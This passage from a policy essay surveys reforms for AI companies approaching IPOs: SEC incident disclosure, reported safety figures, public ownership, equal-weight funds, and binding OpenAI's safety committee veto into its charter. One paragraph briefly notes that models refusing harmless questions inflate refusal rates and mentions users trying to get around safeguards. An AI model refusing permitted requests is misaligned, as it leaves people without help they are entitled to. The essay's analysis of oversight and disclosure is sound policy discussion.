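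Other proposals would improve what listed companies report. Strauss and colleagues want Form 8-K to include an item for AI incidents, modeled on the 2023 rule for cyberattacks. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance asking companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects. In *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, Jia argues that the SEC should begin with such guidance and add targeted rules later, as it did with cyberattacks over 12 years. A new 8-K item probably wouldn't have led GM to disclose its faulty ignition switch either, because the company would still have had to judge the problem material, and the people who file the form would still have had to hear about it.

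*Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025), from the same project, asks for regular safety figures, such as how often a model refuses requests, how often users try to get around its safeguards, and how many harmful outputs it produces. The company would report these figures whether or not anyone judged a particular incident to be material. But refusing harmless questions also raises a model's refusal rate, and a company that searches hard for harmful outputs will look worse than one that doesn't. Outside auditors would have to check how each company counted.

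Some reformers would rather give the public a share of ownership. Roosevelt Institute's *How to Keep Big Tech from Deciding Our AI Futures* quotes two of its leaders, Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker, as saying that voters "do not get to elect OpenAI's board". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national fund that would receive half the shares in the big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. At OpenAI, the fund's ordinary shares would not let it appoint any directors. The government would also own half of a company it was supposed to regulate, which would make the dependence Lee describes much worse.

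Lee would reduce that dependence by changing how people save, for example by offering funds that hold equal amounts of every company in an index. In an equal-weight S&P 500 fund, the ten largest companies would make up about 2% of the fund instead of 40%. Savers would lose less if a law hurt AI companies, but they would also miss much of the gain if those companies did well, so many might not choose such a fund.

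The easiest reform for OpenAI is to confirm publicly that the Foundation's rights and the SSC's contract will survive a listing, as Not For Private Gain has requested. If the confirmation were in the prospectus, investors could sue if it was false, but OpenAI and the Foundation could still change the arrangement later. OpenAI could go further and write the SSC's right to refuse a release into the charter's article on public benefit, where any change would need the Foundation's written approval. That would be easier before the IPO, while OpenAI can still negotiate the amendment with a limited number of shareholders. The Foundation could still agree to weaken the right later, so California and Delaware would also need to add such a change to the list of steps that require 21 days' notice.
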